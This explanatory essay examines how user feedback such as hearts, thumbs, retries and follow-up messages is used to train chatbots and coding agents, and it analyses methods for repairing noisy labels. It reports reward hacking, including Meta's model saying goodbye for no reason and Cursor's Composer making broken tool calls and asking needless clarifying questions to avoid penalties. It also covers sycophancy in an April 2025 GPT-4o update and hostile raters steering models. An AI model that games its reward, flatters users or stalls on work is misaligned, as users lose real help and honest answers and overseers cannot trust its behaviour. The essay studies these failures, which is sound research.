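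Users responded in large part to tone. The trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, though their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

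### The goodbye habit

The aggressive model began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. When another user greeted a model trained on hearts, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The moderate and aggressive models also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

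Han and colleagues traced the habit to their training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People often heart the last message of a conversation they have enjoyed, so a heart on a farewell may be a response to the whole conversation.

The reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye belongs only at the end. But earlier chatbots presumably seldom said goodbye to someone who had just said hello, so its training data would have contained few badly timed farewells that got no heart. Once training pushed the policy towards farewells, the policy produced many replies of a kind that was rare in that data.

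The paper reports no visible reward hacking in the moderate model and describes trying several weights as an effective way to limit over-optimisation. Its own counts make this look less reassuring, because the moderate model achieved only about a third of the aggressive model's gain in hearts but showed more than 60% of its increase in "bye." The smaller weight prevented the absurd repetitions but not most of the shift towards farewells.

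As a remedy, the team proposes rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is high. In the experiment, they mixed the objectives by weight and gave each its own prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the four candidates on the prompts meant for hearts. Under the proposal, a goodbye in reply to "hello" would score too low on helpfulness to earn the heart reward, while a goodbye to someone who was leaving could still earn it.

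The idea is sensible, but the team left it for future work. It would also not discourage gushing praise in an otherwise helpful answer unless the helpfulness model penalised it. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* team later chose not to optimise predicted thumbs directly.

### Labels from behaviour at Chai Research

Few users leave hearts, but every chatbot user either sends another message or stops, and some press a button to get a different reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used actions like these as labels in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They worked on an app from Chai Research where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

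The team tried several rules for turning user behaviour into binary labels. One labelled a reply good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. Another labelled it bad if the user asked for a replacement (a "retry"). A third combined the two. The team then trained small reward models, based on GPT-2, to predict the label from the recent conversation.

They never updated the chatbot. For each message, it wrote four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This limits the damage a bad reward model can do, because it can only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Generating four replies also makes every conversation more expensive.

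In a 30-day A/B test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three of these reward models with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, each with a margin of about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back a month later, so conversation length was a poor guide to which of these models would retain the most users. A retry clearly shows that the user disliked a reply, but people can continue a conversation because they are enjoying it or because they haven't yet got what they wanted.

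As the training set grew from 62,000 to 24 million examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, and the trend had not levelled off. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. The MusicRL paper lacks this kind of evidence on data volume, although the evidence here concerns conversation length, the outcome the labels most directly encode.

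Explicit ratings did worse. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% to 10%. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding replies that users love. This suggests that Meta may have lost useful information by training on hearts and leaving out thumbs-down.

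The comparison between stars and behaviour is not quite fair, however. The authors judged the star-based models by conversation length, which is the direct target of a reward model trained on continuation, and they had stars for only a small share of replies. They report no retention results for the star-based models. Length predicted retention badly in the 30-day test, so star ratings might have looked better on retention, which the company cares about most.

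Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot end conversations early, because users tend to leave hearts at the end. Chai's system chose replies by whether the user was likely to continue, which made conversations longer. In both cases, the chatbot's behaviour changed to match when the positive label tends to appear.

### Cursor and feedback on the current model

Meta's reward model learned from users' reactions to earlier chatbots. When training made goodbyes more common, the reward model couldn't learn that users disliked the change because it had no new reactions. The coding tool Cursor avoids much of this problem by repeatedly collecting feedback on the model it is training. Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

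Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains the feature on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

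0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the policy learns to show nothing when a suggestion would probably annoy the programmer. Cursor could set a different threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor trains the policy with a policy gradient, the family of methods to which MusicRL's REINFORCE belongs. It estimates how to change the model's parameters θ from

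∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)],

where s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward and J is the average reward. E is an average over suggestions from the current policy. As soon as the parameters change, the old suggestions come from a different policy, and averaging over them no longer gives the right direction. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects new decisions, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours.

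The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. The new model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That is useful, since unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

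Meta couldn't easily do the same with hearts. Users accept or reject every suggestion Tab shows, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A million replies from Meta's aggressive model would include about 28,000 goodbyes. If those received hearts at the model's average rate, only a few dozen would get one, which is too few to train a reward model to predict when a goodbye is welcome.

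Tab also has no separate reward model that the policy could learn to exploit. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that for this reason, using live feedback directly reduces the risk of reward hacking. In one set of its A/B tests, training on live feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. The difference is small, and longer watch time doesn't show that the direct method is harder to exploit.

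Cursor's experience shows that reward hacking can continue even without a flawed model that predicts human preferences. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

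Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because failed attempts at a task were penalised and broken calls were not, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also began to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. In Tab, Cursor deliberately gives zero reward for doing nothing to discourage bad suggestions, but a similar incentive in Composer would have made the rate of editing fall sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

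Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is more likely in live training but less likely to go undetected, because real users are trying to finish real work. Each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report." This is only partly convincing, because Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, while the reward was encouraging them. Fresh feedback can correct habits that users penalise, but others can persist until an engineer notices them.

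Programmers also give more information than a yes or a no, because they usually go on to write the code they wanted. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used this code to train a code-completion system at Tencent. When the system makes a suggestion, the researchers record the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, the researchers treat whatever now fills the gap as the correct answer. Another language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and the researchers train the system to produce that answer directly. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

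Dong and colleagues argue that this works because programmers are responsible for the result and therefore correct flawed suggestions. Their final code can still contain mistakes, but unlike a thumbs-down, it shows the system what to write instead. The method depends on users finishing the job themselves, and people rarely rewrite a poor reply from a companion chatbot.

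## The case for repairing the labels before training

When users don't fix a poor reply themselves, a developer has to infer their opinion of it from a rating or the lack of one. Researchers who favour repairing the labels argue that training goes wrong when it treats the rating as the opinion. A user forms an opinion, decides whether to rate, and may then hit the wrong button or rate in bad faith. A developer who can estimate how often each of these happens can infer the opinion from the rating and train the reward model on that. Much of the mathematics comes from research on recommender systems, which have long had to learn from clicks.

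### Silence is not dislike

Meta's reward model counted every unmarked output as a failure. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to avoid this. It divides outputs into four groups, based on whether the user liked the output and whether the user acts, and only liked outputs with a user who acts get a mark.

Write p for the chance that the user likes an output and q for the feedback propensity, here the chance that the user acts. If the two are independent for any given output, Bayes' rule gives

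P(liked | no mark) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The numerator is the chance that the user likes the output but leaves no mark, and the denominator is the total chance of no mark. For an output with p = 0.6, the chance that the user liked it despite leaving no mark is 0.54 / 0.94 = 0.57 if people rarely click on outputs of this kind (q = 0.1), and 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23 if they usually click (q = 0.8).

| Why the output has no mark | q = 0.1 | q = 0.8 |
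|---|---|---|
| The user liked it but did not act | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| The user disliked it, and would have marked it if pleased | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| The user disliked it, and would not have marked it anyway | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Nobody knows p or q in advance, so Wang and colleagues train two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates p and becomes the reward model, and the other estimates q. For each batch, the current estimates give the probabilities of the four groups, and both networks train on those probabilities as if they were fixed labels. An unmarked output with a 0.57 chance of having been liked counts as 57% of a like and 43% of a dislike. The updated networks then give the group probabilities for the next batch.

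The team tested the reward models on outputs with known true labels and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every output the average label.

| Dataset | What counted as the true preference | Silence treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness rating | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
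| UltraFeedback | overall score from GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer assuming that silence means dislike. Several older methods also drop this assumption, and ImplicitRM improves on them slightly. The researchers then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, the share of safe responses was 84% with the untreated reward model, 91% with the best rival and 93% with ImplicitRM. Training lasted 20 steps, probably too few to show whether a policy would learn to exploit the repaired reward model.

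Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback in all these tests. They took datasets in which every response already had a rating, converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, and hid some of the likes. The simulated users always acted on outputs they liked and acted half the time on outputs they disliked. The researchers then removed or restored marks at random to reach a chosen share. Having users act more often on outputs they liked violates the method's assumption that liking and acting are independent, but this is harmless because acting on a disliked output leaves no mark.

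A more serious problem is that every liked output had the same chance of being marked. The simulation therefore leaves out the difference that ImplicitRM is meant to handle, such as that between factual answers, which people copy, and chatty replies, which they enjoy but leave alone. The equal chance also means that R² can make the repair look more useful than it is. If one in four liked outputs is marked, a model that predicts marks will give scores about a quarter as high as they should be. Its R² will be poor, but it will still put the outputs in the right order, which is most of what a policy needs. The safety results suggest that the repair did more than rescale the scores, but they don't show that it can correct for differences in how likely liked outputs are to be marked.

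The benefit was largest when marks were scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead in R² over the untreated model was about 0.65 when 10% of liked outputs got a mark, and about 0.10 when 90% did. Real hearts are much scarcer than even the 10% rate. If users liked half of Meta's replies, they hearted about one liked reply in 500. By the formula, the chance that a user liked an unhearted reply is then 0.4995, compared with 0.5 for all replies. At that rate, a missing heart is almost no evidence of whether the user liked the reply, so the reward model has to learn nearly everything from the few hearts there are.

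Even unlimited data would not separate p from q, because the marks show only how often each kind of output gets marked, which is the product pq. Meta's users may have hearted "bye" messages at twice the average rate because they liked them twice as often, or because the end of a conversation made them twice as likely to act. The hearts would be the same either way. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get from users' true opinions. But the proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, which is possible only if the method has separated p from q correctly.

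Nothing in the published equations ensures that the "liking" network learns liking rather than acting. The two networks have the same design and mirror-image losses, so the equations would be equally valid with the names exchanged. If both networks started from the same values, each would settle at the square root of the marking rate. In the earlier example, users like 80% of both factual and chatty replies, but copy 40% of the factual ones and 1.6% of the chatty ones. With equal starting values, the reward model would estimate that users like 63% of the factual replies and 13% of the chatty ones. Those estimates are closer to the truth than 40% and 1.6%, but they still rank the factual replies far above the chatty ones. Real training starts from random values, which makes the networks differ but doesn't move either towards the right answer.

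A company could get the missing information by asking a random sample of users to rate outputs. If nearly all of them answered, it would learn p for those outputs directly and could then work out q from the ordinary marks.

### Marks that are wrong at different rates

ImplicitRM also assumes that every mark is a true like. Wang and colleagues leave misclicks to later work, and an overlapping team took them up in October 2026 in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *CleanRM* allows both likes and dislikes to be wrong, at rates that vary from one output to the next. Nearly everyone will mark down a reply that moves a meeting to 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but people will disagree about a reply that offers sympathy where another would have offered practical help. Pan and colleagues count this disagreement as error too, because they assume that one of the two replies is truly better.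 Someone who thinks that users are the right judges of their own preferences would call it a difference in taste.

For a given output, let μ be the chance that a true like turns up in the data as a dislike, and ν the chance that a true dislike turns up as a like. Let L₁ be the reward model's loss if the label is "like" and L₀ its loss if the label is "dislike." CleanRM replaces these with

corrected loss for an observed like = [(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

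corrected loss for an observed dislike = [(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose the data lose 30% of likes and flip 10% of dislikes, so that μ = 0.3, ν = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.6. An observed like then costs 1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀, and an observed dislike costs 1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁. Now take an output that the user truly liked. It appears as a like 70% of the time and as a dislike 30% of the time, so its average cost is

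0.7(1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀) + 0.3(1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁) = (1.05 − 0.05)L₁ + (0.35 − 0.35)L₀ = L₁.

This is the loss the output would have had with a correct label. For an output the user disliked, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the same sum comes to L₀. The subtracted terms cancel the effect of the mislabelled examples, which push the model in the wrong direction.

The correction is right on average but can be far off for any single label. It gives individual labels more weight, which makes training more erratic, so a developer needs more data to smooth it out. The weights grow quickly as μ + ν approaches 1. If Meta had treated replies without a heart as noisy dislikes, and users had liked half of all replies, μ would have been 0.998. Each heart would then have contributed a loss of 500L₁ − 499L₀, which is hardly a usable training signal. This kind of loss correction suits feedback from people who rate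 replies and sometimes make mistakes, but it can't do much about people who never rate.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels alone cannot reveal μ and ν, so they also use a small set of clean labels, amounting to 5% of the training data. A network reads each output and estimates its two error rates. These turn the observed label r, which is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, into an estimate of the true one:

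estimated true label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With the rates above, an observed like becomes 1.5 and an observed dislike becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but they average 1 over the outputs users actually liked and 0 over the outputs they actually disliked.

The team then compares the repaired examples with the clean ones using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. Each example is a point whose position depends on its label and the meaning of its text. The method finds the way to move the repaired points onto the clean ones with the least total movement, and training adjusts the error rates to reduce that total. For example, if people's dislikes of sympathetic replies are often wrong, the repaired labels on those replies should come to resemble the clean labels on similar replies.

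CleanRM had the highest R² on the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used. On HelpSteer, the untreated reward model scored −0.19, worse than predicting the average label for every output. The strongest of 20 rival methods scored 0.29, and CleanRM scored 0.34. On UltraFeedback the three scores were 0.38, 0.47 and 0.48, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they were 0.65, 0.77 and 0.80. When the researchers replaced the separate error rates with a single rate for all outputs, CleanRM's HelpSteer score fell to 0.10. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired rewards gave safe responses to 79% of HarmBench's prompts, compared with 67% for the untreated rewards and 75% for the strongest rival.

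Here too the errors are artificial. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the correct labels and used its predictions to set each label's chance of being flipped. This is more realistic than flipping all labels at the same rate, but the errors still come from a model that takes the text as input, so another such model has a good chance of learning them. Nobody has yet shown that the error rates in real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback are as easy to learn. CleanRM's unbiasedness theorem, like ImplicitRM's, holds only if the estimated rates are the true ones. Unlike ImplicitRM, CleanRM has some evidence about those rates from the clean labels.

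It is hard to tell how much the noisy labels contributed, because the main comparison has no reward model trained on the clean 5% alone. For HelpSteer, that would be nearly 2,000 labels. Both methods build on an existing reward model that already predicts preferences fairly well, so a few thousand clean labels might be enough to improve it substantially. For a dataset the size of Meta's, 5% would be 50,000 labels from experts or repeated annotation, and the original reason for using thumbs was to avoid that expense.

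### Careless and hostile raters

Error rates depend on the rater as well as the output. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public Meta chatbot whose users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Crowdworkers who reviewed the rated replies agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. This is one of the few direct checks on ratings from real users. The disagreements put an upper limit on the share of careless or malicious ratings only if the crowdworkers were right, and they may have misjudged some replies because they had not asked the questions themselves.

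*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find unreliable users. The method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and flags any label in the held-out part that contradicts the model's prediction. The simplest filter removes every flagged label. A better one also counts how often each user's labels are flagged and removes everything from users who exceed a threshold, because people who mislabel one example tend to mislabel others.

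In one benchmark, simulated users each submitted about ten messages and labelled them as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were unreliable. A safety classifier trained on labels from only the reliable users had an error rate of 4%.

| What the unreliable half did | No filter | Remove suspicious labels | Also remove suspicious users | Remove exactly the unreliable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
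| Labelled at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything as safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Submitted only subtly unsafe messages, marked as safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter removes most of the damage from cruder misbehaviour, but it increases the damage from users who submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them safe. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of attack realistic. They suggest that the problem arises partly because the model has no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from.

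They also tried the idea on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers had judged each message as a good or bad contribution to the conversation. Considering a user's other messages again improved the detection of bad ones. However, this tested the detection of rude or nonsensical messages, and a polite user can still give dishonest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

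The filter is hard to apply to thumbs for two reasons. First, it needs several labels from each user, and most users leave few or none. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a user would have to receive about 10,000 replies to leave ten hearts. Second, most people would agree on whether a message is safe, but they may not agree on whether they like it. The filter cannot distinguish a fan of harsh noise music who keeps marking down pleasant clips from someone who reverses labels for fun. A filter based on disagreement would therefore help a dominant group of users push other styles aside, as the MusicRL team feared.

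Later work has made the threat look more serious. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single hostile user's votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone, including what it presented as fact.

### Verdicts in the next message

Users who ignore the thumbs may still write "that's wrong" or "shorter, please." In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such feedback in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative about the previous reply, 1% were positive, and 82% expressed no clear opinion. This is far more feedback than the thumbs and hearts in other products supply, but nearly all of it is negative.

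The team had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort each follow-up into one of five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and put unclear cases in the neutral middle level. The team treated a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because people seldom keep discussing a useless answer. It also reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive where the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns. Dropping the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 labelled replies.

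The four remaining levels are ordered, so the reward model, WildReward, estimates the chance that a reply deserves more than a 1, more than a 2 and more than a 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these chances. For example, chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores have a fixed meaning, so a developer can compare replies to different prompts.

Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on benchmarks in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The 8-billion-parameter version was less accurate than the best conventional reward model on RewardBench (86% against 95%) and on a benchmark of ordinary human preferences (62.5% against 64.6%). But it beat the best rival, 69.7% to 62.8%, on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore attractive style and choose the factually correct answer. The researchers think it did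 better there because users complain about long, wrong answers. That is plausible, but WildReward is also built on a newer language model than its rivals, which may account for part of the lead.

The number of users mattered as well as the amount of feedback. Among datasets of the same size, those drawn from ten times as many users produced better reward models. This gives some support for collecting feedback from all of a product's users rather than from a few keen raters.

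People often object when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, so even an accurate record of their reactions marks down proper refusals. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check the negative labels for such cases, and it corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. In tests where the right answer was to refuse, a 4-billion-parameter WildReward was 90% accurate with the corrections and 29% without them. But on harmless prompts, where the right answer was to help, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97% to 72%, a drop the researchers don't discuss. The 572 labels thus moved the reward model from rarely favouring refusals to favouring them too often. The balance is better than before, but a repair that depends so heavily on so few labels is fragile. Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to try to filter similar cases out of Meta's hearts, and a more careful check might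 have served them better.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to improve a policy through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy to make the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses with the highest and lowest WildReward scores formed the pair. The policy's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for pairs chosen using a conventional reward model's scores. When the team instead collected all the responses before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Scoring the policy's current responses therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward model, much as fresh feedback mattered to Cursor.

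Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, then used a smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the feedback. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Peng and colleagues' stronger model appeared more accurate in a manual check of 200 messages, so a stronger model may detect feedback better. But Liu and colleagues also found that praise was a poor guide to quality. In one of their two sources, a website where people compare chatbots, many users praised a model for going along with attempts to get around its safety training.

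They therefore concentrated on complaints, and asked whether a complaint's content could teach a model more than the bare fact of it. GPT-4o-mini rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, sometimes seeing the complaint and sometimes not, and the researchers trained two older models on the rewrites. For comparison, they used KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely without any rewriting. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

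| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to randomly chosen prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

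Training on plain praise and complaints helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna. Most of the other gains came from training on a stronger model's answers, and on WildBench, answers to random prompts worked best. Using the content of the complaints raised scores on short questions and lowered them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and complete, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences follows the instructions less closely.

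Their explanation points to a weakness in using follow-ups as labels, since many follow-ups add something the user had not said before. If someone asks for a plot and then writes "could you label the y-axis?", counting that message as a complaint penalizes the first reply for not following an instruction the user had not yet given.

A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoids classifying messages altogether. It shows the policy the user's follow-up and checks how this changes the probability the policy gives to each token, or word fragment, of its earlier reply. The training signal for a token is

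log [π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation)],

where both probabilities also take account of the reply's earlier tokens. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet," and complains. With the complaint in view, the policy would no longer write the extra words, so their signal is negative and training makes them less likely. If the user just changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the policy learns almost nothing. This is a neat way to handle the 82% of follow-ups that contain no clear verdict.

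The gains are mostly modest. After training on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With 14,000 random conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7%, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones. If a user pushes for an unsafe answer, the policy may become more willing to give one when it sees that follow-up message, and training would then make that willingness permanent.

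*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used cruder signs of satisfaction from BlenderBot's public conversations, such as the length and sentiment of the user's next message. Human judges preferred the resulting chatbots overall. But optimising for longer conversations led to more controversial or unfriendly replies, presumably because people stay to argue. Optimising for positive reactions could reduce such replies.

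### What a perfect repair would recover

All four repairs are meant to recover what users really think. If users prefer flattery, a perfect repair will reproduce that preference. Suppose people like 80% of flattering replies and 60% of frank ones. Once ImplicitRM has correctly accounted for users who gave no feedback, the reward model will score the flattering replies higher, and the policy will learn to flatter.

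CleanRM could treat users' fondness for flattery as error if the company chose auditors who mark flattery down to supply the clean labels. But the correction works only if users' marks carry some information about the auditors' verdicts. If users like 80% of flattering replies whether or not the auditors approve of them, then μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.8. These add up to 1, so the corrected loss divides by zero, and the company would have to rely on the auditors' labels alone for such replies.

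The safety gains reported for these methods need the same caution. Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues trained their safety reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the "true preference" is an annotation of how much harm a response could do, so recovering it makes a model safer. But real users sometimes want the harmful answer, as the complaints about refusals in WildChat show. WildReward learned not to penalize refusals only after another language model was used to override 572 of those complaints.

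## The case against making user approval a training target

If a model can still learn flattery from perfectly corrected labels, a company might do better to keep user approval out of the training objective. People who take this view accept that ratings carry information. A jump in thumbs-down ratings can reveal a broken release, and a single rating can point engineers to a conversation worth reading. But they object to training a policy to produce whatever a model of user approval scores highest. The policy will learn the easiest way to get a thumbs-up, which is often something other than giving a better answer.

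Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 3% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, and a flattering opening adds 2 percentage points to both figures. A chatbot that never flatters and is right 70% of the time gets a thumbs-up on 2.4% of its replies. Raising its accuracy to 80% lifts the rate to 2.6%, so among chatbots that don't flatter, thumbs are a usable guide to accuracy. But the first chatbot could reach 4.4% by flattering everyone, without becoming more accurate. Flattery works on any prompt, while each gain in accuracy takes new knowledge or skill, so training on thumbs will mostly teach flattery. More ratings wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that the company knows the rates exactly.

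Gaming is also unusually hard to detect when the reward is user approval. A policy that games approval influences the judgement of the people whose ratings would have revealed the problem, whereas a policy that games a maths test produces wrong answers that a better test can expose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a form of sycophancy in which a model omits counterevidence, or builds its reply around the user's assumption, without ever stating that it agrees. A filter for gushing phrases would miss this, and users can't mark a reply down for omitting evidence they have never seen.

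### How a sycophantic ChatGPT passed its tests

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

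OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them into one model. During reinforcement learning, the model receives several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

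In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes, including the thumbs reward, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The post reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

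The update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it. The only doubts came from the staff who try out each model by hand, some of whom reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

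*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

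The A/B test supports the opponents' argument more than any other part of this episode. Such tests include thumbs among their measures, so a model trained to earn thumbs should do well on them whether or not it has improved. Measuring daily return didn't reveal the problem either, because the sycophantic version also had a higher rate of return. This weakens one of the reasons Han and colleagues chose hearts, which was that users who gave more of them were more likely to return.

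Still, users did reject the update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal of them complained right away about unearned praise. These users may have been a minority, or flattery may please people in a single reply but annoy them over several days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second possibility. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A defender of training on approval could reply that OpenAI measured approval over too short a period, and neither post refutes this.

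### Whether the thumbs reward was new

OpenAI's two posts differ on how long thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had been part of training. In the first, OpenAI presented it as an established input, one of the user signals it uses to teach models to apply its rules. In the second, published on May 2, it said the April update had added a reward based on this feedback. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the feedback for a couple of years.

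Both descriptions could be true. For example, earlier models might have used thumbs to choose training examples, and the April update might then have made them a separate reward. OpenAI's posts don't establish whether thumbs had been used as a reward before. If they had long been one without causing trouble, the mistake was giving them too much weight. But if the April update was the first to use them this way, approval failed as a training target on the first attempt.

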